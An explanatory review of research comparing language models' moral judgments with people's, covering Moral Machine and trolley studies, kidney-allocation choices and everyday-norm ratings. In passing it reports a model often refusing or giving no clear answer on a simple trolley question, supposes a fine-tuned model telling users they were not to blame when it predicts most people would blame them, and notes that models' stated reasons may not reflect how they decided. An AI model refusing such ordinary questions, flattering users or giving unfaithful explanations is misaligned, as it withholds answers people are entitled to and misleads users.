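# Whether language models agree with people more on dramatic moral dilemmas than on everyday social situations

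## The claim, and what counts as dramatic, mundane and agreement

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write replies to questions or instructions. People ask them for advice on quarrels, favours and hard choices, and for some years researchers have compared the models' answers with people's judgments on the same cases. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), early work tested whether models could predict those judgments. A common view of the results is that models agree with people on life-and-death dilemmas but misread small social situations.

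The view that language models agree with people more on dramatic moral dilemmas than on everyday social situations combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that models match people on dramatic dilemmas, which are high-stakes cases where each option sacrifices something serious. The second is that models match people less well on everyday social situations, which are common, usually low-stakes encounters where norms of manners, fairness or obligation apply. Comparing the two requires the same measure of agreement for both. This is difficult because studies of dilemmas tend to collect choices between two outcomes, while studies of everyday norms often collect ratings on a scale.

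### The trolley problem and two ordinary cases

The best-known dramatic dilemma began as an example in an essay on abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) described the driver of a runaway tram whose only choice is which of two narrow tracks to take. There are five workmen on the first track and a single workman on the second, and the tram will kill whoever is in its way. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people accept that the driver should steer towards the one man but are appalled by the judge, even though both cases put one life against five. Foot argued that the driver must injure somebody either way and so should do the least injury possible. The judge would be injuring one person to help others, and the duty not to injure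 is generally stricter than the duty to help.

Philosophers and psychologists later varied the case to find out which details change people's judgments. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 people responded to three versions. In Switch, a bystander can divert a trolley from five workers onto a track where it will kill one. Loop is the same except that the one worker's body stops the trolley from reaching the five. In Footbridge, the bystander has to push a large man into the trolley's path. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The participants were volunteers on a viral website, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages do not describe any national population.

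*Defending the Suberogatory* (Atkins and Nance, 2015) discusses two cases from ordinary life, both taken from the philosopher Julia Driver. In the first, which concerns manners between strangers, a train passenger wants the window seat, but taking it will keep a happy couple from sitting together. In the second, which concerns what friends owe each other, someone has a free day when a friend who once helped her move apartments needs the same help. Atkins and Nance agree with Driver that taking the seat or refusing to help is "suberogatory", meaning bad but not forbidden.

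Hallie Rose Liberto rejects that category, arguing that each such act turns out to be either neutral or impermissible once the details are filled in. For example, taking the seat is plainly wrong if the couple announce that this ride is their last time together before one of them goes to war. The dispute matters for testing language models. If most people think the passenger is a little selfish and no worse, a model that has to answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable" has no accurate answer available, and whether its reply counts as a match depends on where the researchers drew the line. Trolley cases avoid much of this problem because they are designed to force a choice.

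### Stakes, and what tends to come with them

Stakes are how much harm or benefit depends on the choice, from a moment's annoyance to death. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, used much the same notion to study 135 disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault. They had a language model rate the stakes of each dispute from 1 to 7. The bottom of the scale is for matters of taste or etiquette that everyone forgets within days, and the top is for disputes involving physical safety, a child's welfare, custody or financial ruin. They instructed the model to leave blame out of the rating and noted that two disputes can be equally hard to judge but differ greatly in stakes.

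An earlier version of the scale also scored features such as how reversible the consequences were, but the researchers dropped those scores because they mostly rose and fell with severity. This is a reason for some caution when comparing dramatic and everyday cases, since stakes seldom vary alone. Trolley cases also differ from family quarrels in several other ways.

Consensus, the share of people who give the majority judgment on a case, can vary even when the stakes are the same. Switch and Footbridge put the same number of lives at risk, yet a large majority agrees on Switch while people split almost evenly on Footbridge. Everyday disputes also range from near unanimity to an even split. If a model did worse on divided cases, a careless choice of examples could make that look like an effect of stakes.

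Dramatic and mundane cases also differ in how familiar they are. Few people will ever decide who gets a kidney, but *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) observes that nearly everyone will have to cope with awkward in-laws or an argument about the office fridge. The amount of context differs too. A trolley case takes a few sentences and leaves out who the people are. In that paper's dataset, posts whose writers the forum cleared of blame averaged about 400 words, and each post was written by one party to the quarrel, who chose how to frame it.

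Situations also differ in whether the people involved know each other, and much of moral psychology is about strangers. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) classified 369,161 forum posts and found that in 44%, someone did something that the other person in a relationship disapproved of. In 24%, someone failed to do what the other person wanted or expected. Rudeness came up in 21%, and politeness was a more prominent issue between people who were not close. The train seat and the friend's move are therefore different kinds of everyday situation, and a model could handle one better than the other.

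None of these features follows strictly from the stakes, and neither does a case's source. Some of Chen and colleagues' disputes concern an appropriate gift, but others concern the care of a relative's child, and a child's welfare ranks highest on their scale. Driver's train seat case comes from philosophy, but only a window is at stake. A study that counts everything from philosophy as dramatic and everything from Reddit as trivial will misclassify both the childcare disputes and the train seat.

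### Moral norms and conventions

Everyday situations also mix moral norms with conventions, which psychologists have tried to keep apart. In the 1970s Elliot Turiel began asking young children about transgressions such as one child hitting another and a child wearing pajamas to school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how, once a child had said an act was wrong, Turiel and his collaborators asked whether it would still be wrong if the teacher or principal allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. A child who answered yes to both was treating the norm as moral, while one who thought that permission or a change of place would make the act all right was treating it as a convention. Most children separate the standard examples this way by their fourth birthday.

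Turiel also tied moral norms to harm, justice and rights, and this link has drawn objections. Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his own water glass before drinking from it. Participants' answers about this apparent breach of table manners resembled their answers about hitting, even when the hosts had said that spitting was fine. Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment with an extra question and found that 71% thought the spitting had a bad effect on the other guests, so harm may explain the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether Turiel's account holds across cultures is still an open question.

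The distinction between moral and conventional norms doesn't depend on the stakes, so it doesn't separate dramatic cases from everyday ones. Pushing a classmate off a swing is a moral wrong that usually has modest consequences, while a driver who ignores the convention about which side of the road to use, which a government could change, may kill someone. Real disputes are often hard to sort. Nguyen and colleagues found that many grow out of norms that philosophers have traditionally called conventional, and the Australian National University, where they worked, reported that the co-authors sometimes disagreed about which posts were moral.

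*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 datasets and excluded etiquette, on the ground that impolite behaviour is not the same as wrong behaviour. That rule is reasonable for a survey of ethics, but it means that research on "moral judgment" can omit cases like the train seat. A claim about everyday social situations therefore has to draw on research about manners too.

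### What a model can agree with

Agreement is how closely a model's judgments match those of a stated group of people, by a stated measure. Both the group and the measure matter, and the human judgments used for comparison can take several forms.

The simplest is an average. People give each behaviour an appropriateness rating, a score for how fitting it is in a given setting, and the researchers take the mean. The Global Study of Everyday Norms, which *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses as its reference, did this on a large scale. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, made by placing 15 behaviours in 10 situations. A common measure of agreement with such averages is the mean absolute error. If *m* is the model's rating of a scenario, *h* is the average human rating, and there are *n* scenarios,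 then

mean absolute error = (1/*n*) × Σ |*m* − *h*|,

so that zero is a perfect match. Correlation captures something else, namely whether the model's ratings rise and fall with people's. A model that rated every behaviour exactly one point too high would have a perfect correlation and a mean absolute error of 1.

Researchers can instead compare the model's verdict with the majority's. A verdict is a choice between categories, such as acceptable or unacceptable, or which party is at fault. The usual score is the share of cases in which the model picks the category that most people picked, so a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% majority.

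The full spread of answers preserves information that the other two forms discard. If 60 people in 100 call an action acceptable and a model calls it acceptable every time, the model matches the majority but misses the spread by 40 percentage points. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the distribution of models' judgments with the distribution of people's on 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. On questions about norm violations, *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that the answers of every model tested had lower entropy than people's, meaning they were less widely scattered. At the dramatic end, larger models align closely with the overall preferences people expressed in the Moral Machine, a very large online study of choices for self-driving cars. But *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that their answers show these preferences in an exaggerated, almost deterministic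 form, so whether they match people depends on the measure.

Many of the verdicts on everyday disputes come from r/AmItheAsshole, which had 2.8 million weekly visitors in 2026. Posters describe a non-violent conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other party, everyone or nobody, or say they need more information. After 18 hours, a program labels the post with an official verdict, taken from the highest-scoring comment. Chen and colleagues instead counted how many comments gave each judgment, partly because votes tend to favor the majority or official view.

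Nguyen and colleagues found that 55% of the forum's posts in 2019 ended with the verdict that the poster was not at fault, so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with the forum more than half the time. The voters are also unrepresentative of people in general, since they are mostly young men in North America, according to Clausen and colleagues. Yudkin and colleagues found that a representative sample of 510 Americans reported similar dilemmas, which suggests that the forum's cases are fairly typical but doesn't show that those Americans would have reached the same verdicts.

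### Predicting, sharing and justifying a judgment

A model can agree with people by predicting their verdict or by sharing it. One case in the debate over Turiel's work is a son who eats chicken the day after his father's death. Hindu participants in India condemned this because they believed it would keep the father's soul from salvation, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. An American who knows about the belief can predict the Indian verdict perfectly without sharing it, and so can a language model. The model has to predict other people's verdict when it is asked "How appropriate would most people find this?" and give its own when it is asked "Was this wrong?", so good answers to one question are weak evidence about how well it would answer the other.

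A model's ability to predict people's judgments and the judgments it gives users may also depend to different degrees on the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, much of which contains people judging each other. Fine-tuning, the later training on examples and feedback that turns the pretrained model into an assistant, shapes how it responds to users. A model could correctly predict that most people would blame the user and still tell the user that they were not to blame.

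Agreeing with people does not show that a model has judged correctly. Clausen and colleagues separate descriptive ethics, which studies how people judge, from normative ethics, which studies what is right. Agreement scores belong to the descriptive side. Chen and colleagues likewise say of their Reddit majorities that pooling many opinions does not by itself show that the pooled opinion is right or better justified. So a model that disagrees with the majority about a family quarrel has not necessarily made a moral mistake.

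### What would confirm or refute the claim

The claim would hold if the same models, compared with the same group of people by the same measure, came close to human judgments on dramatic dilemmas and fell clearly short on everyday situations. Because people disagree among themselves, a sensible standard for "close" is how well one person's answers match everyone else's. The gap should also appear under more than one measure. Attributing it to stakes would further require that it persist when the cases compared have similar consensus, familiarity and context, involve similarly close relationships, and fall under the same kind of norms.

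The claim is easier to refute than to support, because it fails if models either misjudge dramatic dilemmas or do as well on everyday situations as on dramatic ones. There is already some evidence against the everyday half. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models came closer to the average human rating than nearly all individual people did, by mean absolute error. That result covers only the prediction of norms in the United States. The title of *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* indicates that models do less well at capturing how norms differ across societies. A model could therefore predict American norms better than most Americans, misjudge how much norms vary elsewhere, and still give its users verdicts that other people would reject.

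## Agreement with people on life-and-death dilemmas

Much of the evidence on whether models match people on dramatic dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose whether a car with failed brakes should keep going or swerve. In one case, keeping going kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

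### How the preference scores work

The scenarios varied nine attributes. Six were the characters' species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the car had to swerve to save them, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. A program mixed the attributes largely at random, so over millions of decisions each attribute appeared with many combinations of the others.

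This allowed the researchers to isolate the effect of one attribute with a statistic called the average marginal component effect. For age, it is

score = P(the young survive) − P(the elderly survive),

where each probability is an average over everything else that varies. The score for age was 0.49.

A simplified example with invented percentages shows how to calculate such a number. Suppose that the only other thing that varied was which group was crossing legally. Visitors save the young in 85% of choices when the young are crossing legally and in 64% when they are jaywalking. If the two situations are equally common, the young survive in 74.5% of choices and the elderly in 25.5%, so the score is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. A score of 0 means that the attribute made no difference on average, and a score of 1 means that it determined every choice. In general, if the score is *s*, the favoured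 group survives in (1 + *s*)/2 of the choices.

The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Preferences for women and for pedestrians were weak. Countries differed mainly in how strong the preferences were. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives among 130 countries, but its score was still positive, at 0.374.

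Visitors could not say that the car should ignore an attribute. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) put simpler versions of the questions to American and British participants. Among those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When other participants could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every attribute tested except the number of lives.

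The Moral Machine's creators replied that the wording had made equality attractive, because only the other two options mentioned killing. Bigman and Gray had also tried an equality option that mentioned killing, and 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex. The creators then released answers from 585,531 of their own users, who had set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment at the midpoint. These users still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, but their most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment.

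The human baseline is therefore reliable for the number of lives, less certain for age, and weak for sex, fitness and status. A model that departs from the Moral Machine scores on fitness may be closer than those scores to what people say they want.

### Models on the same dilemmas

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) wrote the scenarios out as text and asked four models to pick "Case 1" or "Case 2". The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 received 10,000 scenarios and the others 50,000 each. Llama 2 made a clear choice in about 80% of its scenarios, and the other models did so in at least 95% of theirs.

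Takemoto calculated the nine scores for each model and measured how far they were from the human scores. If *m*ᵢ is the model's score on attribute *i* and *h*ᵢ is the human score, then

distance = √ Σ (*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)²,

so that zero is a perfect match. With nine attributes, a distance of 0.9 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.3 on each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to people and PaLM 2 was farthest away. Most of the models saved humans before pets and larger groups before smaller ones, as people do, but GPT-4 did both more consistently than people.

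PaLM 2 slightly favored saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often answered that fewer people would die, which was false. Some of the disagreement in 2023 may therefore have come from misreading the scenario rather than from valuing lives differently.

A follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), covered 52 models released up to late 2024. The smallest distance was 0.6, for a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The median was 0.9 both for proprietary models and for open models with more than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. Some small models did much worse, and two versions of Google's Gemma 2 reached 2.0.

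These totals combine agreement in direction, meaning which group a model favours, with agreement in strength, meaning how often it favours that group. The approximate scores for people and for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, show how the two can come apart:

| Preference | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Young over elderly | 0.5 | 0.2 |
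| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | above 0.5 |

GPT-4o's preferences closely match people's on the number of lives and on sex. On several other attributes, they point in the same direction as people's but differ greatly in strength, and on fitness they point in the opposite direction. For humans over pets, people score 0.6 and GPT-4o scores 0.9, which means that people save the humans in about 80% of choices and GPT-4o does so in about 95%.

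Several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reversed people's usual preference on fitness and tended to save the less fit. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus also favoured people of low social status. Many people choose equal treatment on these traits when they can, so these reversals are weaker evidence of moral disagreement than a failure to save more lives would be.

Some versions of the same model also differed from each other. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, with a score of −0.7 for pedestrians, while a later version favoured pedestrians, with a score of 0.7. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, updates did not reliably bring models closer to people's preferences.

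The extreme scores should be read with caution because the human figures average over millions of people who disagree, while each model is a single system. A person who always saved humans before pets and the larger group before the smaller, and tossed a coin when neither rule applied, would be following unremarkable rules. Yet that person's distance from the human average would be about 0.9, the same as the median proprietary model's. The extreme scores matter more if millions of users consult the same model, because its answers then replace a range of human opinions with one.

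### Larger and newer models

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. The distance between the models' judgments and people's fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models, and large models differed less from one another than small ones did.

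Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, made judgments closer to people's than other models of similar size did, especially among smaller models. Release date made no difference once Takemoto accounted for size and reasoning. But 95% of the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so a slow improvement would have been hard to detect.

There is less evidence on models from 2026. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines Moral Machine choices by several models, including Qwen 3.6 35B, and treats each model's answers as a mixture of several rankings. For Qwen, the mixture predicted the choices better than a single ranking. Two models could have similar overall rankings but component rankings that disagreed. Similarly, a model could be close to people overall, favouring the same groups on average, but differ from them in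 particular cases.

### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

The studies by Takemoto and bin Ahmad compared each model with a worldwide average. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the language of the question matters by giving 19 models 460 scenarios translated into 107 languages. The researchers kept six of the attributes: species, number, age, sex, fitness and status. For each attribute, they recorded how often the model saved the group that people tend to favour, as a share from 0 to 1. They called the distance between the model's six shares and the human shares misalignment, which can range from 0 to √6, or about 2.45.

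Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 series, scored below 0.6, where a lower score means closer agreement with people. Even a score of 0.6 means a typical gap of about 24.5 percentage points on each attribute. GPT-4o Mini was the farthest from people because its choices were nearly all-or-nothing. For example, it saved humans over animals every time, which did not reflect the minority of people who chose otherwise. Llama 3.1 70B differed from people mainly on the sex attribute.

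Misalignment varied between languages, but it was not generally lower in widely spoken ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish. The comparison is rough because the human data are sorted by country, so Jin and colleagues had to match countries to languages using numbers of speakers. They also relied on Google Translate and checked only some of the translations.

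The English result for Llama 3.1 70B also shows that the same model can look twice as far from people in one study as in another, depending on the method. Jin and colleagues found a misalignment of 0.58 over six attributes, which is a typical gap of about 24 percentage points in the share of choices. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found a distance of 0.7 over nine attributes, which is a typical gap of about 12 points. The studies used different attributes and wording. Jin and colleagues also took each model's most likely answer, which can push its scores towards the extremes, while bin Ahmad and Takemoto left the models' usual randomness in place.

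### Switch and Footbridge again

Wording has an even larger effect on the classic trolley cases. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on Switch and Footbridge. In Switch, where pulling a lever diverts the trolley, GPT-4o answered yes to "Should I pull the lever?" 14% of the time when the prompt mentioned the trolley problem only by name. Most of its other replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the case in full, GPT-4o said yes every time. All four models said yes at least 94% of the time when given the full description or when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible.

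Two further results cast doubt on these figures. Nine days earlier, GPT-4o had answered yes to the original question 30% of the time, with the same model version and settings. GPT-4o mini kept answering yes in a variant that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its near-perfect agreement with the majority on Switch may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes.

The models disagreed on Footbridge. GPT-4o did not endorse pushing under any wording. The reasoning model o3-mini endorsed it in 2% to 71% of its replies, depending on the wording, and GPT-4o mini's rate rose to 92% when it was asked whether pushing is permissible.

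Human answers to these cases also vary between studies, but less than the models' answers do. The volunteers in the 42-country study split almost evenly on Footbridge. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that only 27% of its sample of younger and older adults accepted the push, while 65% accepted the sacrifice in Switch. The models therefore agree with most people about Switch, though their answers are more uniform than people's. Whether they agree with people about Footbridge depends on the model, the wording and the human sample.

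Newer models also disagree about Footbridge. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models gave different verdicts on the case and justified them with different moral theories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected pushing the stranger on the ground that it uses the stranger merely as a means.

### Who should get the kidney

Trolley cases are so famous that models' training data probably includes many discussions of them. Decisions about who gets a scarce kidney are less familiar, and the stakes are equally high. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between two patients who needed the only available kidney. People had faced the same choices in three earlier studies.

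The human answers came from three kinds of task. In one, everyone judged the same 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In another, 289 people compared eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs, so the researchers could rank the profiles. In the third, 150 people judged some pairs in which one patient was better placed in every respect and others designed to divide opinion. Most participants came from Western, educated populations.

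When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. People also favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

The models also weighed attributes differently from people. All of them agreed with people about the two highest-ranked and the two lowest-ranked of the eight profiles. For the four profiles in between, people usually put age before drinking habits, but many models did the reverse. Some models based every choice on a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who rarely drank.

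The models' agreement with people differed most clearly between easy and divisive cases. When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and the models matched them closely. When considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient most people had not chosen. For example, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had been waiting. A life was at stake in both kinds of case, so high stakes alone do not make models agree with people.

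Each model's answers also varied far less than people's did. Across the 14 pairs, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority choice. The share of a model's answers that went against its own usual choice ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dickerson and colleagues defend this comparison, even though one person asked the same question 60 times might also answer consistently. They argue that a hospital or agency might consult one system repeatedly, in which case the spread of that system's answers is the right thing to compare with the spread of human opinion.

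When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it across most of the scenarios, but the models seldom did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Training on human decisions made models agree with people more often. Before training, four small open models correctly predicted individual people's choices between two patients only 54% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned them on 3,960 decisions, the best reached 77%. The fine-tuned models also began to choose the coin flip, the option for people who were undecided, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

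### The reasons models give

Models and people could make the same choice for different reasons. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) collected the explanations that dozens of models gave in 640 trolley-style cases, then used another model to sort them into 16 types. Consequentialist reasons appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution to society. Deontological reasons appeal to duties or rules, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

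The models relied more on rules when the two groups were the same size and more on outcomes when one group was larger. This contrast was sharper in more capable models. The models appealed to outcomes most often in questions about age and least often in questions about sex.

The order of the task also affected the models' reasons and decisions. On a scale from −1 for purely deontological reasons to +1 for purely consequentialist ones, their reasons averaged 0.05 when they reasoned before deciding and 0.23 when they decided first and explained afterwards. They saved the larger group in 79% of the relevant cases when they reasoned first, but in only 64% when they decided first. How closely a model agrees with people about saving the larger group therefore depends partly on whether it reasons before answering.

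Samway and colleagues did not collect reasons from people, so their results cannot show whether models and people agree for the same reasons. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The reasons models gave after choosing were less closely connected to their choices than the reasons they gave beforehand.

### Which preferences models share with people

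Language models agree with people on a few strong preferences in life-and-death dilemmas. Large models usually save humans before pets and more lives before fewer, and they accept diverting the trolley when the question is clear. They match people less reliably on age, since GPT-4o favours the young much less than people do. Several models reverse the human preference on fitness and status, although that preference largely disappears when people can choose to treat everyone equally. In most of these cases the models' answers also vary less than people's, so the models match the direction of human preferences better than their strength.

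The claim that models agree with people more on dramatic dilemmas is mostly false for dilemmas that divide people. Models disagree with one another about the Footbridge dilemma, and in the contested kidney cases they often side with the human minority. In the cases of close agreement, a large majority of people give the same answer, as they also do in some everyday situations.

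## Agreement with people on how appropriate ordinary behaviour is

The strongest evidence that language models understand everyday situations comes from a survey in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, by Strimling and colleagues. The study used 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus and flirting at a job interview, made by pairing each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 settings. The behaviours included belching, whistling, praying audibly and taking a selfie, and the settings included an elevator, a church, a family dinner and one's own room.

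The human ratings came from 555 Americans recruited online in January 2023 and balanced by gender, age, political views and education. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The average rating for a typical scenario had a standard error of about 0.3 points, so even someone who knew American opinion perfectly would not have matched the averages exactly.

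### Predicting the average rating

The researchers asked each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario on this scale, and to estimate their average rating to two decimal places without comment. They also explained in the prompt that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. They gave each model each scenario five times and averaged the answers.

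GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that they tested in May 2025, accounted for 89% of the variance in the average ratings. Its mean absolute error was 0.68 points. To find out how good that was, Strimling and colleagues calculated the same error for every participant, using the distance between that person's ratings and the averages. None of the 555 people came as close as GPT-4.5. Three newer models, tested that August, did nearly as well:

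| Model | Mean absolute error | Share of people it beat | Share it beat when rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Rounding matters because people could answer only in whole numbers, but it made the models' results only slightly worse. GPT-5 accounted for the most variance in people's ratings, 91%. It tracked which scenarios people rated higher or lower better than GPT-4.5 did, but its average error was larger. Claude Sonnet 4 accounted for the least variance, 82%, and its answers bunched around a few values such as 3.25 and 7.85.

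### Whether people and models did the same task

The people in this study rated how appropriate a behaviour was, while the models predicted the average rating. That gives the models an advantage. Suppose half of the raters give chewing gum in class a 3 and the other half a 7. The average is 5, so every rater is 2 points off, while a model that answers 5 is exactly right.

Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is an estimate of society's standard more than a statement of personal taste. Someone who calls belching at a family dinner inappropriate is, they argue, reporting what they take the shared norm to be. This is plausible for belching but less so for praying aloud on a bus, since a person may see nothing wrong with it and still know that other passengers would object. The researchers themselves suggested giving people and models the same task.

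In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 320 people who also estimated the average American rating. The models clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers even when asked for a population average, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong. The difference in tasks therefore doesn't explain away the original result, though beating the average person is a weaker result than beating nearly everyone.

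The models may have succeeded partly because they learn from the writing of many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* treats models as aggregators of human opinion, which would make them well suited to predicting averages. Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, adds that the scoring favoured people, because what people typically say defines the right answer. He also warns against confusing knowledge of a norm with an inclination to follow it.

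### The largest errors

The table shows six of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors, along with the other models' errors on the same scenarios. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | −4.7 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
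| Reading in church | 6.4 | −3.7 | +1.6 | −4.1 | −1.5 |
| Reading in class | 7.9 | −2.6 | −0.2 | −5.7 | −4.9 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.9 | +2.4 | +2.5 | −3.7 | +3.1 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.5 |

GPT-4.5 made its worst error on waving to a friend. The other three models came within about a point of the human average on that item, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

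Several of the other errors involve descriptions that leave out what the person is doing or why, and the models often filled in the missing detail differently from most people. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who rated reading in church thought of hymns, prayers and scripture, while three of the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. Reading in class could mean following the textbook or ignoring the teacher, and writing at a job interview could mean filling in a form or answering personal mail.

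That explanation doesn't cover every case. Mumbling usually sounds like a fault, but in a cinema it is the least disruptive way to talk, and all four models seem to have missed this exception. Kissing at the movies is not obviously ambiguous, and the researchers suspect that films and books portray it more favourably than people sitting nearby would judge it. They describe these explanations as speculative and did not test them, for example by asking about reading a hymn book in church.

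Across all 555 scenarios, the models tended to err in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This limits what anyone can gain by averaging several models. If *k* models have errors of the same typical size σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

typical error of the average = σ × √(1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)ρ).

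If the models' errors were unrelated (ρ = 0), averaging four models would halve the error. The six correlations that Strimling and colleagues reported average about 0.49, so averaging four models would reduce the error by only 21%. Adding more models of the same kind would reduce the error by at most about 30% in total.

In the follow-up, Eriksson and colleagues found that averaging models' estimates improved accuracy little, because errors were similar between models and between repeated runs of the same model. Individual people made much larger errors than the models, but their errors differed from one another, so averaging their estimates improved accuracy greatly. Combining people's estimates with models' worked better than using either alone. Asking a second chatbot is therefore a weaker check on the first one's etiquette advice than it seems.

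### Norms in other countries

These results concern the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 90 societies with almost the same prompt, inserting each society's name and using a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The models' average error within a society ranged from 0.68 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4. All four rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average.

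The models underestimated how much societies differ. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 would mean that the estimates varied as much as the survey averages. The ratios averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so the estimated differences were, on average, less than half as large as those in the survey.

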